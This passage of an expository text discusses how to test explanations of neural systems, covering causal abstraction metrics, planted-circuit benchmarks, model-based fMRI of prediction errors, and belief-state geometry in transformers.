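None of the analyses indicated that the chip contains adders. Jonas and Kording write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. They also believe the right structure would be reasonably easy to test once someone had hypothesised it.

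One objection is that a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain. A small team of engineers designed the chip, whereas brains evolved. A neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and other parts of a brain can often take over when one part is damaged. Brain areas may also be more specialised than parts of the chip, which would make tuning curves and lesions more informative in brains.

Jonas and Kording agree that generalising from the chip requires caution, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. The chip ought to be the easier case, since it has only one type of transistor, no noise and far fewer parts. Brains also have rhythms, and brain areas contain very varied cells, so the specialisation of those areas may be partly an illusion.

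In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording used whole video games as the chip's behaviours. This seems a serious weakness, because a game uses many operations at once, while a good neuroscience experiment tries to isolate one. They accept that lesions would have been far more meaningful if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was running. The study is therefore better evidence against exploring a system without a theory than against using lesions or tuning curves to test a theory. The objection takes a different form for an artificial network, because training produced its structure and there may be no tidy hierarchy to recover.

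### The same chip with the explanation supplied

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues supplied a correct high-level description of the 6502 chip and an alignment map from its transistor states to the description's variables. They then made deliberately wrong versions and tested which of more than thirty metrics could distinguish them from the correct one. They did the same for nine other systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a transformer built with *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns a human-readable program into transformer weights.

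Metrics that compared only behaviour, sensitivity to inputs or the information in a system's states were unreliable. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best, but some still missed errors. The researchers built six small tests in which the wrong explanation was indistinguishable from the right one on ordinary data, or failed only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected the error in two of them.

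One reason is that IIA never tests the parts of a system that an explanation leaves out. Suppose the handmade network for two pairs of objects had an extra unit that was 0 for every ordinary input but would reverse the answer at any other value. Interchange interventions would never reveal this, because no source input gives the unit another value. The metric that Méloux and colleagues propose, the causal abstraction error, also overwrites the omitted parts with random values. In the notation used earlier for the network N, the algorithm A and the alignment map τ, it is the average over many interventions i of

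D(run(A, ω(i)), τ(run(N, i)))

where D measures how far apart the two results are. An intervention may set several variables at once, and the comparison can include intermediate variables as well as the output. This metric detected all six errors. Without the random overwriting, it missed two.

For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong explanation almost every time. Explanations that were wrong only on rare inputs took more. One test used transformers, compiled with Tracr, that rank the items in a list. The explanation paired with them was wrong only when the first item was the smallest, which happens one time in 15 for a list of 15 items. The number of interventions needed rose in proportion to the length of the list.

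Random overwriting can push a system into states that it never reaches in normal use. It is debatable whether an extra unit that always stays at 0 makes an explanation wrong, and in one of the six tests the overwriting made the correct explanation look worse. The researchers also wrote all the alignment maps by hand, and they acknowledge that a contrived map could still pass. Even so, the results for the 6502 support Jonas and Kording's guess that the right structure would be easy to test. The transistors had been just as accessible in 2017, but nobody had tested a description and a map.

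### Networks with a planted algorithm

Researchers who study a language model start without a correct description of it. They often search first for a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that performs a particular task, and then try to work out what the circuit computes. To test whether a search method finds the right circuit, they need networks whose circuits they already know.

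Tracr provides fully understood networks, but they differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share units. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a more realistic collection of 86 small transformers, each trained to contain a known circuit. Eighty-five of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified circuit for identifying who receives an object.

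The training rewarded a network for answering correctly, for responding to interchange interventions on the circuit as the algorithm predicts, and for not responding to interventions on anything else. An earlier version of the procedure lacked the last requirement, so it could produce a network that passed every test on the intended components even though other components also influenced the answer. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 networks in the main evaluation until both kinds of intervention had the right effect 100% of the time on the validation inputs.

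They then compared five search methods. One, ACDC, replaces the signal on one connection at a time and discards the connection if the output barely changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates the effect of each replacement from the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A variant of EAP averages the gradients at several points between the original signal and its replacement. They scored each method on how well it ranked connections inside the known circuit above those outside it.

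ACDC and the variant of EAP did best, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. A method that learns which connections to keep was close behind, while plain EAP did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than one from that method about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which mostly used circuits worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between these two methods. The scores measure rankings, so a high score does not mean that a method returned exactly the right circuit.

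It is unclear how far these results apply to other networks. The planted networks' weights were distributed similarly to those of ordinarily trained networks. The planted networks also resembled ordinary ones more closely than Tracr networks did in how their accuracy changed when components chosen by ACDC were removed. But each planted network performs only one task, and its gradients were unusually small, possibly because of the special training. The small gradients may explain why plain EAP did badly.

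Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails it won't give faithful results in large models. The small gradients make that conclusion risky for gradient-based methods, which could fail here and still work elsewhere. The training may also have favoured ACDC, since it used interventions similar to ACDC's.

### Networks trained in the ordinary way

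Search methods need a score to compare circuits. The usual one is faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit preserves the model's output when researchers replace all the signals outside it, for example with signals from another prompt. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is also the better one. They counted a circuit as better if it gave the same answers as the full model more often on new prompts.

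For ten InterpBench networks, researchers swapped some parts of the known circuit for other parts and compared the resulting variants in pairs. When they replaced signals from outside the circuit being tested with signals from other prompts, the worse variant got the higher faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the network. When they replaced those signals with zeros, the range was 8% to 70%. Sometimes a variant scored higher than the known circuit while reproducing fewer of the model's answers.

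They then examined circuits that four search methods had found in ordinarily trained language models, on four tasks. When they used signals from other prompts as replacements, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. One cause is that the replacements change the inputs to the circuit itself, so a circuit can score well because it still works on unusual inputs. When they selected 100 persistent errors of this kind and restored some of the original signals, the ranking reversed in 96 of them.

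Their measure of the better circuit also relies on replacing the signals from outside the circuit, and it is based on the model's answers, so a circuit could score better without containing more of the parts that the model normally uses. In ordinary models, the true parts are unknown. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that on the task of identifying the recipient, each combination of search method and metric found a different incomplete set of the attention heads that people had previously identified by hand. Some of the mismatch could be due to errors in that original analysis.

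More limited claims do carry over to ordinary models. He and colleagues tested claims about how many attention heads are needed to carry the answer to a task. They ran interchange interventions on sets of heads and checked whether the model then preferred the source prompt's answer. Their theory gives a minimum for the average number of such trials needed to establish a claim:

log(1/α) / D*

Here α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim, and D* is the average information each trial provides against the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. With α = 5% and D* = 0.01, the test needs at least about 300 trials. If no permitted experiment can distinguish that mechanism from the actual one, D* is zero and no number of trials is enough.

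Before testing 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues registered the claims and the number of trials they expected to need. They established 220 of the claims, nine in ten of them within the range they had predicted. Each claim was that a set of attention heads is enough to carry the answer, which leaves open how the model computes it. When the researchers instead evaluated every candidate set on the same 100 prompts, they accepted false claims close to the threshold 38% of the time.

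A circuit established in one network may not exist in another that does the same task about as well. Among ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point, one run carried the answer in a single attention head and reached 99% accuracy, while another needed five heads and reached 97%.

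## Studies that match a predicted quantity to recorded activity

A theory may predict how some hidden quantity rises and falls from moment to moment, and researchers can then look for internal activity that follows it. They can do this in a brain or an ordinary language model, where, unlike with the 6502 chip and the planted circuits, they don't know the right answer in advance. Brain scientists call this method model-based fMRI. They have used it mostly to study learning from reward, because simple theories of reward learning give an exact number for every trial.

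### Computing the hidden quantity

According to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which two psychologists published in 1972, a learner expects a reward V on a given trial and receives a reward r. The difference is the prediction error, which changes the expectation for the next trial:

δₜ = rₜ − Vₜ
Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ + αδₜ

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far each error moves the expectation. Suppose the rewards on three trials are 1, 1 and 0, and the learner starts with an expectation of 0.

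| Trial | Reward | Expectation (α = 0.5) | Error (α = 0.5) | Error (α = 0) | Error (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | −1 |

With a learning rate of 0.5, the errors are 1, 0.5 and −0.75. With a learning rate of 0, the expectation never changes and the errors equal the rewards. Researchers could not tell from any recording whether a brain region was computing prediction errors at this rate or simply responding to reward.

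The researcher usually estimates α from the person's choices, which requires a further assumption about how values lead to choices. A common one is that a person chooses option a with probability

exp(τQₐ) / Σ_b exp(τQ_b)

where Qₐ is the learned value of option a, the sum runs over all the options, and τ determines how consistently the person picks the best one. If τ is 4.9 and two options have values of 0.75 and 0.25, the person picks the better one about 92% of the time. The researcher looks for the α and τ that make the person's actual choices most probable.

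The fitted model gives a prediction error for every trial. To predict the BOLD signal, the researcher treats each error as the neural activity at the moment of the outcome and convolves the series with the haemodynamic response function h. In the example, the third trial contributes an upside-down response because its error is negative. A regression then estimates how strongly the recorded signal in each voxel follows the prediction.

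Prediction errors tend to be large at the start of an experiment and small once people know what to expect. Chatham and Badre point out that standard processing filters out this slow decline, because scanner noise is strongest at low frequencies, and that the small, rapid errors that remain may be too fast to show up in the BOLD signal. Some researchers keep changing the rewards so that the errors stay large, but this can make errors and rewards even harder to tell apart.

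### How much a wrong learning rate matters

Choices often provide only a rough estimate of the learning rate. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, calculated what happens when a brain region follows prediction errors with one learning rate, α, and the researcher assumes another, α′. If the chances of reward stay the same throughout a long experiment, the correlation between the two series of errors is

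ρ = (α + α′) √((2 − α)(2 − α′)) / (2(α + α′ − αα′))

One of the earliest model-based fMRI studies reported that its results hardly changed when the learning rate went from 0.2 to 0.7. This is expected, since the formula gives a correlation of 0.91 for these two rates.

Even in the worst case, with one learning rate near 0 and the other at 1, the correlation between the two sets of prediction errors is about 0.71. At a rate near 0, the expectation hardly changes, so the errors vary only with the current reward. At a rate of 1, the expectation is the previous reward, so the error is the current reward minus the previous one. The current reward accounts for half the variance of that difference, so the correlation is √½.

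For an experiment with 50 trials and a signal as strong as the noise, Wilson and Niv's formula gives a t statistic of about 6.9 with the correct learning rate and 4.0 with the worst possible one. Both are significant at the usual threshold of 0.001, which requires a t of about 3.5. Researchers who only want to know where the brain carries prediction errors can therefore tolerate a badly wrong learning rate.

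The same robustness makes the test poor at distinguishing between explanations. Suppose the researcher assumes a learning rate of 0.3, but the region responds only to rewards. The correlation between the rewards and the assumed errors is 0.92, so the expected t is about 6.0. The region would almost certainly pass the test for prediction errors, as would a region that computed them, so passing hardly changes the odds between the two explanations.

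Wilson and Niv checked this with scans of 16 people from an earlier experiment, in which one option paid either nothing or 40 cents with equal probability. They analysed activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, using every learning rate from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For most people, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst rates differed by less than 2, which statisticians consider barely worth mentioning.

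In a second data set, the payouts drifted over time, and the choice of learning rate changed what a region seemed to represent. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, correlated significantly with prediction errors at low rates and with expected value at higher rates. At a low rate, the expectation lags behind the payouts, so the errors follow the payouts, while at a high rate the expectation follows them. A region that responded to payouts could therefore appear to represent either quantity.

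### Separating errors from rewards

A true prediction error should rise with the reward and fall with the expectation. Researchers can test the two parts separately by fitting

y = β₁r + β₂(−V) + noise

and requiring both coefficients to be positive. In a region that responds only to reward, β₂ should be zero. This is a stricter mapping assumption, and it gives the hypothesis about prediction errors a way to fail that the single regression lacks.

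Entering reward and expectation as separate regressors also makes the results much more sensitive to a wrong learning rate. Katahira and Toyama (2021), in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, simulated 20 patients with a learning rate of 0.2 and 20 healthy people with a rate of 0.4, giving both groups an equally strong neural response to prediction errors. They then analysed everyone with a rate of 0.3, since several studies of depression had used one rate for all participants. The patients wrongly appeared to have a weaker response, by 0.68 standard deviations when the prediction error was a single regressor and by 1.96 when reward and expectation were separate. Reward doesn't depend on the learning rate, so separating it leaves the expectation, which a wrong rate distorts.

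In principle, the researcher can estimate the learning rate from the BOLD signal instead. *Cortical and Hippocampal Correlates of Deliberation during Model-Based Decisions for Rewards* does this by adding a second regressor, the derivative of the predicted quantity with respect to the learning rate. In the three-trial example, the derivative of the errors at α = 0.5 is 0, −1, −1. If the brain's learning rate is 0.6, the errors are 1, 0.4 and −0.84. Adding 0.1 times the derivative to the original errors gives almost the same values: 1, 0.4 and −0.85. The researcher can therefore use the weight on the second regressor to tell how far off the assumed rate was, provided the signal is strong enough to estimate that weight.

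Another solution is to choose a task in which the rival explanations make different predictions. For example, Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017) designed a task to separate two kinds of reward prediction error, one for the value of a situation and one for the value of an action. They reported evidence for both in *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning*.

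### Learning when there is no reward

The cleanest way to avoid mistaking a response to reward for a prediction error is to remove the reward. Gläscher, Daw and colleagues did this in *States versus Rewards* (2010) to test a theory about how people plan. According to the theory, people learn in two ways. In model-free learning, they store how well each action has turned out. In model-based learning, they learn what leads to what, which requires no reward, and use that knowledge to work out the best action.

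Eighteen people saw an abstract image, pressed one of two buttons, saw a second image, pressed a button again and saw a third. Each button led to one image with a probability of 0.7 and to another with a probability of 0.3. In the first session of 80 trials, people pressed the buttons indicated on the screen and earned nothing. They then learned how much money each final image was worth, and in a second session they chose freely.

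Gläscher and colleagues supposed that people keep an estimate T of the probability that an action leads to a given image. When an image appears, the state prediction error is

δ = 1 − T

and T for that image increases by ηδ, where η is a learning rate. The estimates for the images that did not appear shrink by the factor 1 − η. If two images start at 0.5 each and η is 0.2, the first to appear produces an error of 0.5, and its estimate rises to 0.6 while the other falls to 0.4. If the other image comes next, the error is 0.6.

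On the first free choice, 13 of the 18 people picked the better button, so they had evidently learned something about the images. But as Chatham and Badre note, the participants might have worked out the probabilities only at that moment, by recalling earlier trials. According to the theory, they were already learning from errors during the first session, when they made no choices that could reveal this learning.

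The scans from that session supported the theory. State prediction errors correlated with activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain and in the right parietal cortex. The researchers had chosen these locations from the second session's data, so the first session was an independent test. Reward prediction errors, which could occur only in the second session, correlated with activity in the ventral striatum. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, with 28 people in the scanner, again found activity that correlated with state prediction errors in the lateral prefrontal cortex and with reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum.

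Gläscher and colleagues made only modest assumptions about how the error would appear in brain activity. They thought the lateral prefrontal cortex was a likely place, but they searched the whole brain, and they assumed that activity rises linearly with the error. When they sorted trials into small, medium and large errors, activity rose steadily in three of the four regions they had found across both sessions. In the left parietal region, it rose only for the largest errors. Chatham and Badre warn that very different patterns can give the same slope, so a significant slope does not show that the relationship is linear.

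With reward removed, attention is the most obvious alternative explanation for the activity, because people attend more to unexpected images. Gläscher and colleagues argued that an unexpected gain or loss of money should attract at least as much attention. In the second session, however, the absolute size of the reward prediction error explained activity in the parietal and prefrontal regions less well than the state prediction error did. They admit that this does not definitively rule out attention.

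Such a correlation is also weak evidence for the exact learning rule, because someone who just counted how often each image followed each action would be surprised at nearly the same moments. Behaviour provides better evidence for learning with a fixed rate, since such a rule gives recent trials more weight than a count does. The researchers shuffled the order of the first session's trials 1,000 times and refitted the model to the choices in the second session. The true order explained the choices better than 99.6% of the shuffled orders.

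The division between the two systems has since become less clear. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, used a task in which model-based and model-free learning predict different choices. The signal in the ventral striatum, which they had expected to be purely model-free, reflected both kinds of prediction, in the same proportions as people's choices did. Earlier studies whose tasks did not separate the two kinds of learning could not have found this.

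### Prediction errors in a language model

Language models can also improve at a task over the course of a single prompt, without any change to their weights. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, asked whether Llama 3 70B, a model from the same year, does this by computing prediction errors. They considered the temporal-difference error, which extends the Rescorla–Wagner error to tasks with several steps:

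δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the learned value of taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. An action that brings no immediate reward can still produce a positive error if it leads to a better state than expected. For example, if γ = 0.9, the action's learned value is 0.5, and the best action in the next state has a value of 1, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4.

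In the first task, Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, which earned no reward, and then chose again for a reward. It played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds, and often found the best strategy. The researchers fitted three models to its choices and scored them by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. A model that learned from temporal-difference errors scored 2,729. The same model with γ set to 0, which removes the effect of future rewards, scored 2,864. A model that repeated earlier choices scored 5,745, which was worse than chance.

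They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each of Llama's 80 layers, and correlated its features with the errors of the fitted model. The best match was a feature in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. The feature's activation jumped when Llama received an unexpected reward, and also when Llama entered an unexpected state. The second jump is more informative because no reward arrives at that point.

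To find out whether the feature mattered, they switched it off by setting it to zero before each choice. Llama then earned significantly less, and its choices fitted the learning model less well. Switching off the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the errors did not have the second effect. When the researchers instead forced the first feature to a strongly negative value, later layers contained less information about values and errors. The control is a weak one, because a feature unrelated to the errors may be unrelated to the task altogether. A feature that followed reward equally closely would have been a better comparison. (Switching a feature off also has more general limits as a test.)

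In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of artificial learners in a grid of 25 squares. Its predictions were better when the prompt gave the true rewards instead of random ones. Switching off four features that each correlated with the errors at 0.75 or more made its predictions clearly worse, while switching off four unrelated features from the same layers made little difference.

The third task had no rewards, like the first session of Gläscher and colleagues' experiment. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 places in three clusters and predicted each next place. In this task, temporal-difference learning can build a table of how often each place is likely to follow another in the long run. The feature that best matched the errors in this table had a correlation of 0.60 with them. The best match for simple surprise, which depended on the probability of the next place,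 reached only 0.18. This surprise is closely related to the state prediction error that Gläscher and colleagues found in people. The comparison may somewhat favour the table's errors, because the table produces a separate error for every place, which gives more chances of a match. Switching off the feature that best matched these errors reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The original score was close to the maximum, since each step leads at random to one of about four places.

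Like the fMRI researchers, Demircan and colleagues assumed that a particular learning model, with parameters fitted to behaviour, gives the right errors. They also assumed that the system carries the error in one place and in a form that a linear correlation can detect. They found that place by searching for the best match. They did not need the measurement assumption, the function h.

A correlation of 0.58 leaves two thirds of the variance unexplained. In an fMRI study, much of that could be noise, but there is no scanner noise here, so the learning model must be partly wrong or the feature must also respond to other things. The autoencoder may contribute too, because its features cannot be negative and prediction errors often are. Demircan and colleagues accept that the match is imperfect and suggest adding a tendency to repeat choices to the learning model. Their autoencoders were also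 specific to each task, and they tested only one large model.

Later work has approached the question from two directions. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a theorem by Wang and colleagues about a simplified transformer with specially chosen weights. Each of its layers performs one step of temporal-difference learning on all the experience in the prompt:

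w_new = w + Σᵢ (Rᵢ₊₁ + γ w·φᵢ₊₁ − w·φᵢ) φᵢ

The vector φᵢ describes the i-th state, Rᵢ₊₁ is the reward that follows it, and w·φᵢ is the state's estimated value. The theorem shows that a transformer can learn in this way without changing its weights. But the transformer in the theorem recomputes the errors for all past steps in every layer, whereas Demircan and colleagues looked for a feature that tracks the latest error. So the same learning rule can require quite different mapping assumptions, depending on how a network implements it.

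*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that encode prediction errors as a model reasons through a problem. The researchers divide the reasoning into paragraphs and generate several continuations from the end of each. The share of continuations that reach the correct final answer estimates the value at that point. If 40% succeed before a paragraph and 70% after it, the prediction error for that paragraph is 0.3, without discounting (γ = 1). The researchers report using probes to identify a small set of neurons whose activations encode this error. They call these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells associated with reward prediction errors.

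This method avoids fitting a learning model to behaviour, because the errors come from the success rate of the model being studied. However, a paragraph that makes success more likely may also sound more confident or complete a standard step, and a probe could detect either of those instead of the error.

### Decoding a category from a pattern

Some theories predict only that a kind of information will become stronger or weaker, without giving a number for each trial. Researchers can test these theories by training a classifier, or decoder, on patterns of activity across many voxels. Öztekin and Badre (2011), in *Distributed patterns of brain activity that lead to forgetting*, used a classifier to study proactive interference, in which earlier learning makes newer information harder to remember.

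In one experiment, 22 people read a list of five words, spent 14 seconds solving four arithmetic problems, and then judged whether a test word had been on the list. Three lists in a row came from the same category, such as animals. Accuracy fell and responses slowed over the three lists. Two theories predict this decline. In one, the shared category interferes when people store the words, perhaps because they notice that each word names an animal and pay less attention to what distinguishes it. In the other, the category interferes when people try to retrieve the words.

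Öztekin and Badre also assumed that a decoder can identify the category from activity in the lateral temporal cortex, an area involved in word meaning. They trained the decoder on activity during study and tested it on activity during retrieval, and then did the reverse. It identified the category 21.5% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance for ten categories, and did better than chance in every participant.

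During retrieval, the category signal grew from the first list to the second and then levelled off, when accuracy also levelled off. During study, the signal weakened across lists, although the theory that interference occurs at storage predicts an increase. When the researchers trained and tested the decoder on different scanning runs, the growth during retrieval remained significant. The decline during study was no longer significant, but the predicted increase still did not appear. People whose category signal grew more during retrieval also slowed down more, with a correlation of 0.47. The growth did not correlate reliably with accuracy, which makes its link to forgetting less direct.

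The decoder may have detected memory of the individual words rather than their category, since remembering "horse" and "cow" would also produce a pattern typical of animals. Öztekin and Badre reply that successfully recalling the words should have made people faster and more accurate, whereas the signal grew as performance declined. The slower responses may also have caused the stronger signal, because people who think about a test word for longer may produce a larger BOLD response, which is easier to classify.

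Whether a stand-in matters depends on the question. Chatham and Badre distinguish between asking what a region represents and asking when some information is available. If the decoder recognises animals by the imagined movement that animal words evoke, it would be wrong to conclude that the region represents the category. The decoder could still show that category information grows during retrieval, as long as the words evoke movement in the same way during study and retrieval. That condition is difficult to check without knowing what the stand-in is.

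Decoders trained separately for each person can pick up a confound that would cancel out in an ordinary comparison of group averages. Suppose half the participants in a study find one of two conditions harder, and the other half find the other harder. Average difficulty is the same in both conditions, so it would not affect a comparison of average activity. But each person's decoder can still distinguish the conditions by how hard that person found them. If each decoder reaches 60% accuracy, where chance is 50%, averaging across people still gives 60%. The researcher may then conclude that the brain represents the difference between the conditions when the decoders have only detected difficulty.

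Probes of neural networks have the same weakness, but it is easier to test for. In the example of money now or later, a probe for present value might instead follow the amount offered. To check, the researcher can give the network two offers with the same present value, $36 in 50 days and $48 in 100 days. The probe's output should be the same for both if it reads present value, and different if it follows the amount.

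## Studies that predict how information is arranged

A probe for present value or a regressor for prediction errors tracks one quantity at a time. A theory may also predict how activity is arranged across many inputs, such as which inputs produce similar patterns and which produce very different ones. Such a prediction can be far more detailed than a prediction about a single signal, so a system is less likely to match it by accident. But a match supports the theory only if rival theories predict a different arrangement.

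### Comparing distances between patterns

Brain scientists often test such predictions with representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced in 2008. Researchers record a pattern of activity for each of n inputs and calculate the distance between the patterns for every pair, which gives n(n − 1)/2 distances. They then work out the distances the theory predicts for the same pairs and test the theory by measuring how well the two lists correlate.

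Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a system arranges the months in a line or a circle, and compares its activity patterns for January, April, July and October. If the arrangement is a line, the patterns should differ most between January and October, which are nine months apart. If it is a circle, January and October are a quarter turn apart, the same as January and April, so the patterns should differ most between January and July and between April and October.

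The method needs a weaker mapping assumption than a probe. Rotating the patterns or renumbering the units leaves all the distances unchanged, so the researcher doesn't have to specify which unit or direction carries the month. For the same reason, the method can compare a brain with a network that has a different number of units. It still assumes that inputs close together in the theory produce patterns close together in the system.

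That assumption can fail too. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen constructed a worst case in which voxels reversed the distances. A network has no voxels, but other information it stores about the same inputs, such as the length of each month's name, may also affect the distances. Network researchers therefore often use linear regression to look for a few directions in which the predicted arrangement appears, and ignore the rest.

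### Beliefs that form a fractal

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used regression in this way to test an unusually detailed prediction. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. The transformer receives only the tokens, so to predict the next one as well as possible, it has to compute the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities make up a belief state.

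Their main example, a process called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Suppose the process stays in its current state with a probability of 0.7 and moves to each of the others with a probability of 0.15. It then emits the token that matches its new state (A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3) with a probability of 0.6, and each of the other two tokens with a probability of 0.2.

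An observer who starts with no information and sees A should give the states probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Before the next token, the process may move, which changes them to 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. If the next token is B, the observer multiplies them by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the chances of B in each state, and rescales them to add up to one. The result is 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. In general, if the row vector η is the current belief and T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of moving between each pair of states while emitting token x, the new belief is

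η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x.

Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token moves every point, which produces a smaller, distorted copy of the whole arrangement. There are three tokens, so the full set of beliefs is a fractal containing three such copies, each containing three smaller ones, and so on.

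Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief b for every possible input sequence and recorded the transformer's final residual stream vector a, which had 64 components. They then fitted

b ≈ Wa + c

choosing the matrix W and the vector c to make the squared errors as small as possible. The fitted points formed the predicted fractal.

A regression with 64 inputs might produce an impressive picture from very little, so they ran several controls:

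- They repeated the analysis at different stages of training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the errors of the regression fell as the network's predictions improved.
- They fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. The errors were about as small as before.
- They shuffled the beliefs, so that the targets still formed the fractal but belonged to the wrong sequences. The regression then mapped every sequence to the centre of the triangle.

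These controls make it very unlikely that the fractal is an artifact of the regression, but they do not show that the network represents beliefs about hidden states. In Mess3, the probabilities of the next token are a reversible linear function of the belief, so a network that represented only those probabilities could produce the same fractal.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers needed cases where beliefs differ but the next prediction is the same. This can happen in a simpler process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who has seen only 0 and then 1 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who has seen only 1 and then 0 doesn't know whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both should give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next bit, but their predictions for later bits should differ.

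The researchers used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ. The process has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. They compared distances between pairs of belief states, much as in representational similarity analysis. Distances in the transformer's representation matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, and matched distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of 0.31.

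This is better evidence for beliefs than the more striking fractal. The comparison is probably somewhat biased towards beliefs, though, because the researchers appear to have measured the distances after a regression fitted to the true beliefs. They also had to change the mapping assumption, because no single layer represented the 36 beliefs well. They found the arrangement only by joining the residual streams of all the layers into one long vector. Shai and colleagues give the plausible reason that a distinction can disappear before the final layer if it doesn't affect the next token. The theory requires only that the information be somewhere in the network, not in a particular layer.

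The theory also doesn't require a linear arrangement. A transformer built by hand has since solved the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear arrangement therefore comes from training, and researchers could only discover it by experiment.

### A different fractal halfway through

The rule for updating beliefs works through a sequence one token at a time, whereas a transformer's attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how a single-layer transformer deals with this conflict. The layer consists of attention followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. They found the fractal of correct beliefs after the MLP, but a different fractal between attention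 and the MLP.

They explain it as the best approximation that attention can compute. If each earlier token can only add its own correction, the estimated probability of a hidden state S at position d is

P(S) + Σₛ [P(S | token at position s) − P(S)]

where each correction ignores all the other tokens. For the version of Mess3 described above, an A that appeared n positions ago raises the probability of state 1 by 0.267 × 0.55ⁿ. The table compares the estimates with the correct probabilities.

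| Tokens so far | Correct probability of state 1 | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AA | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| AAA | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| AAAA | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AB | 0.32 | 0.35 |

A fourth A should change the belief very little, because the first three have already made state 1 likely. The sum can't adjust for this, so it overestimates the probability of state 1. Such errors distort the intermediate fractal, and the MLP then corrects its shape. Piotrowski and colleagues don't have a full explanation of how the MLP does this.

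The explanation also leads to predictions about the network's parts. The factor 0.55 is 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state, here 0.15. The attention weight on a token should therefore shrink by this factor with each step back, and it did. If x is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative, so an A one step ago is evidence against state 1, while an A two steps ago is evidence for it. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one attention head should not be enough. Networks with one head learned an incomplete arrangement and predicted less well, whereas networks with two heads learned the arrangement given by the equation.

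The researchers had noticed the shrinking attention before they derived the equation, so the equation's match with it is weaker evidence than the need for a second head. The equation fitted best when the favourite token's probability was between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually worse outside that range. Even so, the researchers found both fractals with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation without using the predicted shape, so their result depends less on a flexible fit than the earlier regression did. The same theory of optimal prediction led to two different assumptions about the mapping within one layer, and the one for the middle of the layer required knowledge of how attention works.

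### One large belief or several small ones

The number of hidden states grows quickly with the number of processes being tracked. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a full belief about them varies in 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent, a network can instead keep a separate belief about each one. Each of these beliefs varies in two dimensions, for a total of ten.

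Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of the two arrangements transformers learn. They ran five processes in parallel and gave each combination of outputs its own token, 432 in all, so the tokens did not show that there were five processes. Accounting for 95% of the variation in the residual stream took about 100 dimensions at the start of training and 11 by the end. The full belief would have needed 135. The residual stream had only 120 components, but a network with 480 gave a similar result, so the network did not separate the beliefs merely for lack of room.

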